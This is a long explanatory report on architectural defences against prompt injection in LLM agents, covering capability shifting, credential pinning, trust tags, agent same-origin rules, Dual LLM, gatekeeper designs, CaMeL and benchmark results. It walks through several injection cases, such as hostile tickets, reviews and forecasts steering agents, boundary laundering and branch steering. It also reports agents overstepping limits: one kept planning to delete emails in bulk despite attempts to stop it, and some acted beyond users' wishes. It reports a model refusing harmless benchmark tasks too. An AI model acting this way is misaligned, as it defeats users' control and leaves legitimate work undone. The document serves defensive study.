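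Stored memory is also easy to overlook, because it is a sink when it is written and a source when it is read. Schneider describes a summary that one user causes an agent to save on Tuesday and that becomes context for another user on Friday. The two halves of this attack fall in different cells of a matrix, so the reviewer has to connect them. Brauchler's "persistent world" scenario covers the general problem, but the published matrix has no row or column for memory.

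Schneider therefore gives memory its own zone, alongside input, planning, tool use and messages between agents, and provides a checklist for the boundaries. Reviewers ask, for example, whether unvalidated tool output can enter permanent memory, and whether each stored item has a record of its source. The checklist counts any answer other than "yes" as a gap, but for several questions, including the one about unvalidated output, "yes" is the dangerous answer.

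Messages between agents can also create a route that nobody designed. In another of Schneider's examples, a customer service system has a triage agent that reads customers' messages and a transaction agent that can change accounts. A hostile support ticket manipulates the triage agent into passing on an instruction as part of an ordinary request. The transaction agent carries it out, and a supervising agent logs the change as legitimate because every agent followed the protocol. A reviewer who looked at each agent separately could approve all of them.

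Some data flows are not determined until the application runs. NVIDIA classifies AI systems by autonomy. At its Level 1, the software passes each output to the next step in a fixed order, so designers know the complete data flow in advance. In a fully autonomous system, the model chooses which tools to call and when, and can revise its own plan. Ten tools and five calls allow 100,000 possible sequences, too many to draw.

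With MATA, the reviewer doesn't have to predict the sequence of calls. If the reviewer assumes that an attacker chooses every call, any tool's output may end up in any other tool's arguments, and ten tools give only 90 such pairs to examine. However, many of these pairs will never occur in normal use, and the reviewer cannot tell from the map which ones will. A longer chain can also be harmful even when each pair in it looks harmless, as Trail of Bits found when it combined three classes of violation. Schneider recommends monitoring the whole sequence of actions while the agent runs and comparing it with what the user asked for.

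## How do firms limit what a manipulated model can do?

Firms limit a manipulated model by controlling which tools it can call, whose permissions each call uses, where it can send data and which actions need a person's consent. Developers put these limits in ordinary code, so most of them still work even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. Nearly all of these limits make the application less convenient to use.

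### Tools that change with the context

Many applications give a single model access to every tool at all times. NCC Group instead recommends capability shifting, in which the application changes the list of tools for each request depending on whose text is in the context window. The firm considers this a primary control, not just an extra layer of defence. The mechanism is simple because the application already sends a list of tools with every request and can leave some out.

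Brauchler's Black Hat slides illustrate this with three tools, reboot_server, purchase_product and summarize_profile. The context window starts with only the developer's text, then gains a user's prompt, and finally application data that an attacker wrote. The table below applies NCC Group's rule that a model may use only the functions that the least trusted author of text in its context window could use. It assumes that customers may buy products but not restart servers.

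| Whose text is in the context window | reboot_server | purchase_product | summarize_profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's | Available | Available | Available |
| The developer's and the user's | Removed | Available | Available |
| The developer's, the user's and an attacker's | Removed | Removed | Available if the profile is public |

The last cell has a condition because, according to the slides, developers should keep a model exposed to untrusted data from reading sensitive resources as well as changing them. If the profile holds private details, all three tools must be removed. If it is public, the attacker can still spoil the summary but gains nothing else.

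The application cannot safely restore the model's tools on the next turn, because the attacker's text is still in the conversation, along with anything the model wrote after reading it. Brauchler recommends replacing this text with a placeholder before passing the conversation to any model with privileged functions. This is easier if a second model reads the untrusted text.

An application can also change which tools the model can use as a conversation moves between states. In one of Brauchler's examples, an agent starts in general conversation and moves to a weather state when the user asks about the weather. It cannot access payroll records in that state. However, users cannot see how the states connect and may get frustrated in one that lacks the function they want.

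Bishop Fox's *Otto Support*, a 2026 series of posts about a deliberately vulnerable practice system, recommends registering tools separately for each session and role, so that the available tools depend on who is logged in. The practice system has four permission levels, and on each call its code determines which tools are available to the session's current role. Software frameworks for MCP servers already offer such filters, but developers may skip them because it is easier to register every tool at once.

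Filtering by role would not have stopped the bulk book order in the weather example, because the customer was allowed to buy books and their role did not change when the hostile forecast arrived. Roles limit what dishonest users can do through the model, but protecting an honest user from someone else's text requires a filter that considers the context.

Removing a tool from the model's list doesn't block other ways of calling it. Another post in Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* series points out that an attacker who can reach the MCP server directly can issue privileged commands without going through a model. Bishop Fox therefore recommends that privileged tools also check the caller's role in their own code.

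### Whose authority a call carries

Suppose a model can call a function that deletes user accounts. Developers might run the call with the application's own permissions and add a check that the user is allowed to delete accounts. NCC Group warns that such checks tend to "fail open", because a developer who forgets one leaves the function available to everyone.

In the "fail-closed" design that NCC Group prefers, a call from the model starts with no authority. The surrounding code attaches the user's session token, the credential the website already uses to recognise that user, and the backend applies its normal checks. If a developer forgets to attach the token, the call fails, so the mistake causes a broken feature instead of a security hole.

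The model never needs access to the token. Brauchler calls this arrangement pinning, and describes a variant called proxying in which every operation goes through the user's session. For example, the application can send the model's request to the user's browser, which calls the same public interface the website's buttons use. NCC Group thinks this gives the greatest assurance that the right checks apply.

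Browser makers have adopted part of this advice. According to Parker's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025), Google Chrome asks the user before its agent signs in to a site with a saved password, and the model has no direct access to the password store. Protecting the store does not protect passwords that people type themselves. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested agentic browsers in early 2026 and found that some agents could read text masked on screen, such as passwords.

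Passing the user's token along becomes risky when the call leaves the application. A post on forwarded credentials in Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* series advises against having MCP servers send a caller's token to other services, such as a payment gateway, because the token wasn't issued for those services. It recommends that the server exchange the token for one with a narrower scope or use its own credential. This is compatible with NCC Group's advice, which concerns the application's own interface. But a server that uses its own credential, like Hardy's compiler, holds authority that its users lack, so its code has to check what each user may do.

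Developers can also keep the model from choosing whom an action affects. NCC Group recommends hiding function arguments from the model whenever possible. If the model can change account settings, trusted code should look up the user's ID and pass it to the function. In Include Security's token-reset example, the user's lie would have made no difference if the function had taken the account from the session.

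The model has to supply some arguments, such as which product someone wants or what their email should say, because the session does not contain them. An attacker may also want an action that the user is entitled to take. For example, the weather service's book order would have carried the customer's valid session and correct ID. Session checks and masked arguments cannot detect that kind of manipulation, so an application that reads outside text also needs capability shifting or the customer's confirmation.

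### Labels on stored data

An application has to identify who wrote the text it is about to show the model before it can remove the right tools. Brauchler's slides propose trust tagging, which means giving all application data a trust label and setting the model's capabilities accordingly. The example has three tools, reset_password, retrieve_review and post_status_update. If the data includes a stranger's review, the least-trusted-author rule removes reset_password. It also removes post_status_update, since a stranger has no right to post in the user's name. The model can keep retrieve_review if the reviews are public.

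Developers have to attach the label when someone writes the data, because the text doesn't reliably show who wrote it. Summaries that a model writes need labels too. Treating records that predate the labels as untrusted is the fail-closed choice, but it may disable many tools in an application with a large old database.

Labels also depend on ordinary access control. In Bishop Fox's practice system, a flaw let customers add notes to other people's support tickets. If the application had labelled each ticket by its owner, it would have treated an attacker's note as the ticket owner's. Labelling each note by the account that wrote it would have avoided this.

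### Narrower tools and isolated browsers

Bishop Fox recommends limiting the addresses a tool can fetch to a list of permitted outside domains, and says a tool meant for public web pages should be unable to reach internal systems. It describes a Microsoft server, MarkItDown, that converts documents to a simple text format and fetched any address without checking it. On a cloud machine, an attacker could use it to obtain the machine's own access credentials.

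Trail of Bits recommends that agentic browsers replace broad tools with small ones that each handle one service, such as a Gmail tool. Code can then restrict the tool's arguments much more tightly than it could for a general web request. However, a browser might need dozens of these tools, and the agent would be less useful on new or uncommon sites.

Lists of approved domains help, but Trail of Bits' testers still leaked data through requests to domains on such a list, and also through an ordinary search engine. A narrow tool therefore leaves fewer ways for data to leak, but some may remain.

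Another approach is to isolate the agent from the user's private data. Trail of Bits suggests running the agent's tools in a separate browser instance, or in a minimal sandboxed one, with no access to the user's cookies, history or stored site data. A manipulated agent then cannot read the user's email, sign the user in to an attacker's account or alter the browsing history. A false document can still mislead the agent, and the agent can still leak whatever is in the conversation.

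Isolating the browser has a major drawback, since people like agentic browsers partly because they can act on sites where the user is already logged in. Users could log in again inside the isolated browser when a task requires it, but this is inconvenient and gives the agent access to that account. Some developers offer a "logged out" mode, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief by the industry body Frontier Model Forum that draws on discussions with security experts.

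### A same-origin rule for agents

Trail of Bits has proposed extending browsers' same-origin policy to agents, which would restrict where the agent can send requests but leave the user logged in. An origin is roughly one website, identified by its protocol, domain name and port. The browser would keep a list of origins for each conversation and add the origin of every page a tool loads and every attachment, with each file counting as a separate origin.

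| Origins in the conversation | What the agent may request |
|---|---|
| None | Anything |
| One | Only that origin |
| Several | Nothing |

When the list of origins has more than one entry, nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output, so Trail of Bits would block all requests. Because web search returns results from many sites and its search terms can carry data out, the firm would count it as a tool with several origins and allow it only while the list is empty.

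The rule would stop the attack in which a hostile page sends the agent to collect the user's private email, because once the agent has read the page, it may contact only that page's origin. The rule would not fully stop the Instagram attack, in which the hostile message and the private messages share an origin. The agent could still make requests to Instagram, and Trail of Bits notes that it could send the stolen text to the attacker through Instagram's own chat. If a hostile site is the only origin on the list, the agent could also send it anything the user typed earlier, since the user's words do not count as an origin.

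Trail of Bits calls the approach "flexible and efficient when well-designed" but classes the rule as a long-term proposal that needs further research. Users would quickly notice the restrictions. An agent that had read one shop's prices could not open a second shop's site to compare them. After a web search, the list would hold several origins, so the agent could not open any of the results. The user would have to start a new conversation for the next site.

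In December 2025 Google described a design for Chrome that is looser than Trail of Bits' rule. Parker gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another, which the rule would forbid. Chrome's design sorts the sites relevant to a task into two sets, those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. Data can move between sites, but only to those in the second set.

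This design makes more tasks possible, but it needs a way to decide which sites are relevant. Before the agent moves to a new site, a separate model built with Gemini judges whether the task calls for it. Google keeps untrusted web content away from that model. Part of the boundary still depends on a model's judgement, whereas ordinary code could enforce Trail of Bits' rule from a list.

Chrome's first release used a simpler version that tracked only the second set. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome with Gemini a few weeks later and found that it still met the preconditions for stealing data across sites if a prompt injection succeeded. They carried out the full attack only on ChatGPT Atlas. Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger security, but their agents could do less.

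### Asking a person

Some tasks need both outside text and a privileged action, so removing tools or sites would make them impossible. NCC Group recommends human approval for systems that cannot separate the two, and suggests that most applications ask for confirmation before any operation that changes data. Bishop Fox lists fewer actions that need approval, including creating access tokens, changing who owns an account and running system commands. It also recommends that a second person review any production-level permissions granted to an agent.

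Parker explains that Chrome asks for confirmation before the agent visits a sensitive site, such as a bank or a medical service, or signs in with a saved password. Ordinary code identifies sensitive sites by checking a list. The agent also "will try to pause" before purchases, payments, messages and other consequential actions. The wording is cautious because some of the checks that trigger these confirmations rely on models, which may not recognise every consequential action.

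A user's confirmation of an action should not pass through the model. Brauchler's slides show an agent asking a user to approve a friend request. The user agrees, and the agent calls transfer_funds instead. NCC Group suggests a button in the application's own interface, and Bishop Fox points out that an agent that controls the confirmation prompt can confirm its own actions. To prevent the switch in Brauchler's example, the application's code has to build the confirmation message from the actual tool call, including the amount and the recipient.

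An instruction telling the model to ask before acting is not a reliable limit. Bishop Fox describes a February 2026 incident in which an agent connected to the inbox of an AI alignment director began planning to delete older emails in bulk. The system was no longer applying the prompt that required confirmation, and the agent continued despite attempts from a phone to stop it. No attacker was involved, but one who controlled the model could have made it skip the confirmation.

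Trail of Bits also considers asking people to approve what goes into the model. The browser would show the exact text of an attachment or tool result, including anything hidden on the original page, and warn the user to review it. The firm expects this to work for short passages but warns that it could become "security theater" with long documents, which few people would read carefully.

### Approving without reading

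The same objection applies to approving actions, and Anthropic has published figures on it from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. In March 2026, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that turns the prompts off.

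Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. To test for carelessness, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

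The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a product to promote, its auto mode, which replaces most of the prompts with a classifier, a model that judges each action. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Neither point explains the decline over a session, which is what one would expect if people stop reading repetitive prompts.

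The consultancies advise asking for human approval less often. Bishop Fox reserves it for cases where the model acts with a higher level of trust, and says it "doesn't mean reviewing every response". The Frontier Model Forum expects people to step in only for consequential, sensitive or uncertain actions, while routine steps run on their own. The Forum leaves open whether approvals that people passively click through create an "illusion of oversight".

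Anthropic's figures only partly support this reply. Fewer prompts might prevent the decline, but even early in a session more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command. People may judge a plain question, such as whether to buy 100 copies of a book, better than a line of code. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they don't approve everything, but they may reject a plan only because they want the work done differently. Neither Bishop Fox nor NCC Group gives data on how well people judge the rarer, clearer prompts they recommend.

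Replacing the person with a classifier brings back the problem of one model checking another. Anthropic hides tool results and the agent's explanations from the classifier, so an attacker's text does not reach it directly. In the March tests, the classifier still missed 17% of 52 real actions where the agent went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

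## How can an application use untrusted text without letting it control privileged actions?

An application can have one model read the untrusted text and another take the actions, with ordinary code passing only checked values between them. It can also have a model write its whole plan before it sees any untrusted text. Capability shifting is simpler, but it rules out tasks that need both untrusted text and a privileged action, such as reading reviews and then buying the product. The other two designs allow these tasks, but an attacker can still influence some of the values used in an action.

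### Willison's two models

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models and a controller. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, such as email. The quarantined model reads anything an outsider could have written. It has no tools, and Willison expects it to have "the potential to go rogue at any moment". The controller is ordinary software that runs the tools, calls both models and displays the results.

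Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email.

1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name VAR1 and gives the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the controller shows the user the summary.

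The privileged model never sees the email or the summary, so a hostile instruction in either cannot make it call a tool. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. The privileged model also receives whatever the user types, so an attacker can get around the protection by persuading someone to paste hostile text into the assistant.

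### NCC Group's gatekeeper

NCC Group's gatekeeper design divides the work in much the same way. In Brauchler's example, a customer asks a shopping assistant to summarise a product's reviews. The user-facing model, which can also manage the customer's account, calls a summary function. Backend code passes the reviews to the data-facing model, which in the strictest version has no functions, and combines the two models' outputs into one reply. Both can be instances of the same underlying model, since they differ in the text and tools the application gives them.

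A malicious review can only spoil the summary, as long as the summary stays out of the context window of the user-facing model, which holds the account privileges. The backend therefore has to replace the summary with a placeholder in every later request. If it fails to do so once, the reviewer's text reaches that model, which is the design's single point of failure.

Willison's privileged model can still use text it has not read, for example by asking the controller to email VAR2 to someone. Brauchler's placeholder is static, so the user-facing model cannot use it to pass the text to another tool. That makes the gatekeeper less useful, but it also avoids a weakness later found in Willison's design.

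### Buying a raincoat

Masking prevents a model from buying the product the reviews recommend, because it hides the recommendation from the model. NCC Group's solution is type gating, in which code lets a value through only if values of its type cannot contain instructions. Brauchler's slides give the acceptable types as numbers, choices from a list and objects that are not text.

In the slides' example, a trusted model has tools for buying products, deleting accounts and adding friends. An untrusted model has tools for retrieving reviews, getting the weather and calling a third-party plug-in. When the user asks about the weather, the untrusted model reads the forecast and reports heavy storms, but the trusted model's context window has only a placeholder where the forecast would be. When the user says they need a raincoat, the untrusted model reads the reviews and suggests coat 33. The two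 context windows then contain the following.

| | Trusted model | Untrusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instruction | To be a helpful assistant | To be a tool-calling agent |
| Tool definitions | Included | Included |
| User's message | The user needs to buy a raincoat | The user needs to buy a raincoat |
| Outside content | A placeholder, plus the ID of coat 33 | A review that calls coat 33 a lifesaver |

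When the user asks to buy that raincoat, the trusted model has the ID it needs, and the application asks the user to confirm the purchase. If the forecast had ended with an instruction to order 100 books, only the model that cannot buy anything would have received it.

A malicious review can still influence which coat ID the model returns. Code can check that coat 33 exists, but the coat might still be poor or overpriced, so the confirmation should show the shopper its name and price from the shop's catalogue.

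Brauchler insists that fixed backend code define and check the permitted types. If the untrusted model could certify its own output, an attacker could make it certify an instruction as safe. The permitted choices may include suggested function calls, so the untrusted model can propose an action by choosing from a list instead of writing free text. An attacker could then propose any call on the list, so the list needs to be short and contain only harmless calls.

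If suggesting a quantity requires sensitive information about the user, Brauchler permits the application to pass it to the untrusted model, provided that model has no write operations. The third-party plug-in in the raincoat example may break this condition. If calling the plug-in sends data to another company, a hostile review could cause the model to leak whatever the application had given it.

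### Orchestration trees and state machines

An orchestration tree extends the gatekeeper to applications with many functions. A root model reads the user's request and a list of models recently used in the conversation, then chooses one of several single-purpose leaf models, such as one that interprets weather data or one that changes account details. Backend code starts the leaf and decides what data it receives. The root never receives the leaf's output, so the backend has to deliver the answer to the user without going through the root.

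Sometimes the root cannot choose a leaf because only a service's description shows which one applies. The tree can then include a branch model that reads the description and chooses among its own leaves. Data flows only downwards, from the root to the branches and from each branch to its leaves.

An injection in a leaf can corrupt that leaf's answer or misuse its few functions. An injection in a branch can send the request to the wrong leaf, but only within that branch. Brauchler says that everything a leaf handles should have the same level of trust, so a leaf that reads public text should not be able to edit the user's private fields. The root has the same weakness as the gatekeeper's user-facing model, since an attacker whose text reaches it can use every leaf. Brauchler also warns against letting leaves share data. For each exception, developers must check that the receiving leaf can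 trust everything the sending leaf may have read, which can become a lasting maintenance burden.

In a state machine, where each state offers only a few tools, the risk is that outside text chooses the state. A review that cannot buy anything might still move the conversation into the purchasing state, where the model can. Brauchler offers three ways to deal with this:

- Code changes state only on the basis of the user's own messages, and hides outside text from the model that makes the choice.
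- Outside text can change the state, but each sensitive state starts without the earlier outputs and waits for new input from the user.
- Each state works as the root of its own orchestration tree.

If outside text can change the state machine's state, a malicious review can make the application propose a purchase the user never asked for, though the user still has to agree to it. Brauchler thinks state machines work best where procedures are known and rigid, such as in IT support. They become unwieldy, inflexible and hard to debug in complex systems.

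### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe a wider range of designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so their six patterns are for agents with a limited job.

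| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Pick the wrong permitted action, if it is in the user's prompt |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what goes into a planned call, such as an email's body |
| Map-reduce | A separate model instance reads each document and gives a restricted answer, and a later step combines the answers | Falsify the answer about its own document |
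| Dual LLM | A privileged model handles a quarantined model's results by name | Falsify a result that the privileged model passes on unread |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program, which then runs on outside text | Falsify values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's prompt before a model writes the answer | Affect which material the earlier step selects |

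The paper compares the patterns in a case study of an assistant that finds and organises a user's files. With full access to the command line, the assistant could do any task, including any injected by a malicious file. An action selector would be immune to such files but would lose most of the benefit of having a model search them. Plan-then-execute restores some flexibility, but if the plan includes general commands for finding and moving files, an injection could still make the assistant copy sensitive files to a public network drive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prefer to give each file to a separate model instance that can only answer yes or no, or choose a category. A malicious file can then affect only how the assistant treats that file.

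Reversec's published code for the six patterns shows that fairly short pieces of ordinary code can enforce them. In its plan-then-execute example, a user asks an assistant to email John a summary of their calendar. The plan fixes the recipient and leaves the body blank. Before each call, code compares the model's arguments with the plan and stops if a fixed argument has changed. A hostile calendar entry could therefore rewrite the message, but it would still go to John.

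Reversec's map-reduce example screens CVs. A model converts each CV separately into structured data, and code discards any result that does not match a strict schema. Reversec notes that this works only if the schema leaves no room for arbitrary text. A free-text field for "other strengths" could carry an instruction to the model that compares the candidates. Even without such fields, the schema checks only the form of an answer, so it would accept a false number of years of experience.

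For code-then-execute, Reversec labels every piece of text with its sources, and combined text inherits all the labels. The program stops if it tries to give a quarantined model text from more than one source. Otherwise, a malicious email in the same context window as a confidential calendar entry could cause the model to leak the entry. Reversec calls this a rudimentary version of CaMeL, a more complete system.

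### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, presents CaMeL. It begins with a flaw in Willison's proposal, which Willison acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). For example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right actions without reading the notes, and the quarantined model extracts the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The assistant then calls only the tools the user wanted, but with the attacker's address as an argument, so the document goes to the attacker.

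In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and gives each value tags, called capabilities, that record where the value came from and who may read it. The interpreter also tracks how the program combines values or derives one from another. Willison gives the example of a user who wants to remind Bob about a meeting and has Bob's address in their latest email.

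1. The program fetches the email. The policy always allows this, and the interpreter tags the email as untrusted.
2. The program has the quarantined model find Bob's address. The result must have the form of an email address, and it is untrusted because it came from the email.
3. The program calls the tool for sending email. The interpreter checks the recipient against the policy, sends the reminder if the address is already a trusted one, and otherwise can ask the user.

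The interpreter acts as a reference monitor, which is code outside the model that checks each requested action against a policy. Tracking where data came from and blocking forbidden flows is called information-flow control. In CaMeL, the program fixes which actions are possible, and the policies separately restrict what data can go into them.

The division also has a privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's computer. The company that hosts the privileged model would then never see the user's email.

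The hard part is writing and maintaining the policies. If they are too strict, the system will keep asking the user for permission, and people tire of being asked. The CaMeL paper gives this as a reason that prompt injection is not fully solved. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that makes ordinary users think about security policies.

### Attacks blocked and tasks lost

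The CaMeL paper says the system "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". AgentDojo gives agents 97 ordinary tasks in simulated workplace, Slack, banking and travel accounts, and plants instructions serving 35 attack goals in the data they read. Tests from 2026 confirm that CaMeL blocks nearly all of these attacks, but also show that it prevents agents from completing some ordinary tasks.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided each AgentDojo account among several agents, with one directing the others. They ran 949 attack cases on each model, with and without CaMeL in every agent. They separately measured success on ordinary tasks without attacks.

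| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

Fable 5's task scores are low partly because it often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks it did not refuse, CaMeL reduced its success rate from 91.1% to 84.4%. The loss was also much smaller for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that stronger models write better plans. But on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 lost about 5 percentage points with CaMeL and Fable 5 lost about 21.

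Most of the failures occurred because a CaMeL agent commits to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs a second one can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already provides for that step. For the same reason, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe in advance the structure of the data that each tool returns.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so on this benchmark CaMeL only reduced the number of tasks it completed. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, since attackers who adapt their text have succeeded against every leading model in a large competition. Their tests also used CaMeL without any data policies, so the figures measure the protection from fixing the program in advance, not how well policies would stop a false argument.

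### When the attacker adapts

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models against an attacker that revised its text after seeing which versions succeeded. On GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard blocked every attack with fixed wording but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. It relies on policies rather than on recognising hostile text, so rewording the text doesn't help an attacker if the policies are correct. But on four of the five models, CaMeL also reduced success on ordinary tasks more than any other defence.

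Other designs that constrain an agent's actions may reduce task success less. Progent, which restricts tool calls according to the user's request, and ROPE, which tracks where arguments come from, each lowered it by at most 7 percentage points on AgentDojo. On a set of more open-ended tasks with GPT-4o-mini, however, Progent reduced task success from 46.7% to 6.7%, while ROPE reduced it only to 43.3%. Some of the researchers who ran this comparison also developed ROPE, so a test by another group would be useful.

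CaMeL also uses more computing. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), agents that operate a computer's screen used about 1.6 times as many input tokens and 35 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as undefended agents did across 17 tasks. Part of the difference may be because the test gave the defended agents up to five attempts. The cost, about 32 cents a task, came mostly from the planning model, which had to write long programs covering many possible states of the screen. This cost would matter more to a service with millions of users than to a company protecting a few sensitive workflows.

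### Agents that instruct other agents

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, one to coordinate, one to query a database and one to send messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. Hostile text in the database made the messaging agent also email the summary to an outside address.

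The coordinating agent had followed its own program correctly. It had put the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent, which treated the whole instruction as coming from a trusted user. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", and every successful attack on CaMeL in their benchmark worked this way.

Their solution gives each agent a separate channel for data. One agent can tell another to send "the provided content", but the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against this version, but it completed fewer tasks. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 73.2% to 66.0%. NCC Group addresses the same danger more bluntly, with a rule that leaf output must never reach the root of an orchestration tree.

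### What hostile text can still influence

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks that change which actions an agent takes from attacks that change only the arguments or the answer. The designs in this section are much better at stopping an attack from adding a new action than at stopping it from tampering with a planned one.

In the safest CV-ranking designs from the case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, hostile text in a CV can raise that candidate's score but cannot discredit the other candidates. Similarly, a hostile product review can affect only the assessment of its own product. The researchers consider this acceptable because an applicant could also raise their score with a particularly good-looking CV, and a reviewer could write a glowing review.

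This is a sensible standard, since no design can stop people from lying in documents. But hidden text, such as white text on a white page, influences the score without the recruiter seeing it, so the recruiter can't question it as they could a visible false claim in a CV. The applicant also doesn't have to invent a convincing career. Showing the recruiter the passage behind each score would help. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest something similar for summaries of the best candidates, where an injection could make a model overstate someone's experience.

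Values can also determine which planned action happens. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants a hotel room booked if its rating is above 4. If a quarantined model worked out the rating from reviews, a hostile review could trigger the booking without adding anything to the program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering" and do not count it as a breach of the fixed plan. They also report that when an untrusted value decides which branch runs, CaMeL's interpreter may leave a trusted label on a variable that depends on that choice. Labels can also get lost in an agent's long-term memory. Chang and colleagues note that hostile text saved in one session may return in a later one as trusted guidance.

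Control over values can do the most damage in email. In another case study, a user asks an assistant to reply to a message from an attacker. The plan and the recipient are both legitimate, but hostile text in the message could cause the assistant to search for additional private information and hide it in the reply. A policy that checks only whether the user approved the recipient would allow this. CaMeL can block it if its tags record who may read each piece of data, because the interpreter can then refuse to send private information to the attacker.

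Tags are less useful when the attacker wants to plant a message rather than steal one. Suppose an assistant summarises an outsider's email for the user's colleague, and text in the email makes the assistant include a request to approve a payment. The recipient is trusted and nothing confidential leaves the company. A policy could forbid outside text in any email the assistant sends, but then the assistant could not send summaries of outside emails. The user could check each draft, which is fairly easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice assistant.

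## Why do firms put architecture ahead of jailbreak testing?

Firms put architecture first mainly because a software change can permanently close a route to data or money, whereas a model that resists one hostile text may follow the next. The preference is more about which defences to rely on than which tests to run, and most of these firms also sell jailbreak and prompt injection testing.

### Research posts and service pages

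The preference for architecture is clearest when consultants advise developers. In the Black Hat slides, Brauchler calls guardrails "defense-in-depth measures, not first-order security controls". In *Tales from the Forefront*, an interview on the website of the investor Forgepoint Capital, Bishop Fox says it is "always more impactful" for testers to look at how a model is integrated and to review the controls between components.

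The firms' service pages list a wider mix of work. NCC Group's *Building Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* includes red teaming, which means attacking a system as an adversary would, alongside threat modelling and reviews of how clients develop software. KoreLogic's *AI Security Testing* describes four services, starting with an architecture review and then a test that includes "prompt injection and jailbreaking". TrustedSec's *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment* includes attempts to make a model break its content rules, for example by criticising the client's own products.

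Bishop Fox's *Security Testing for AI* advises that most organisations benefit from both an architecture review and a penetration test. The review examines the design, configuration and access controls without trying to break them, while the penetration test attacks the live system to see whether weaknesses are exploitable. The labels are loose, though. Bishop Fox puts jailbreaks under penetration testing in one answer and the manipulation of a model under AI red teaming in another. It therefore helps buyers to ask, as Bishop Fox advises, what an engagement is designed to evaluate.

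Much of this testing is about unauthorised access and has little to do with forbidden content. TrustedSec looks for breaches of confidentiality and authorisation, and Kroll runs every language model assessment as part of a web application test, according to its *AI Security Testing*. On such a project, testers write hostile prompts largely to find out what the application lets the model access.

Firms' preference for architecture shows more in what they tell clients to fix. TrustedSec notes that clients usually focus on individual findings, and tells them that fixing the root cause will improve their security much more in the long term.

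### The firewall comparison

A web application firewall filters requests to a website and blocks those that resemble known attacks. Brauchler's Black Hat talk begins by imagining that developers invented it in 1991, when websites served only fixed pages and the main risk was that someone would alter them. In this imaginary history, the firewall remains the first and often the only defence as the web develops, and the weaknesses behind it persist. Brauchler thinks developers have relied on guardrails for AI in the same way.

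Guardrails filter requests by what they look like. Brauchler calls them "statistical" because they lower the share of attacks that succeed without ruling any out, and predicts that attackers will get past every one. But a permission check that prevents one customer from seeing another's orders works however the request is worded.

Filtering is harder for a language model than for a website because, as Brauchler's slides put it, safe and dangerous inputs "are not mutually exclusive classes". An instruction to delete a file could be a legitimate office procedure or an attack, depending on who wrote it. A filter that checks only the text has to let some attacks through or block some ordinary work.

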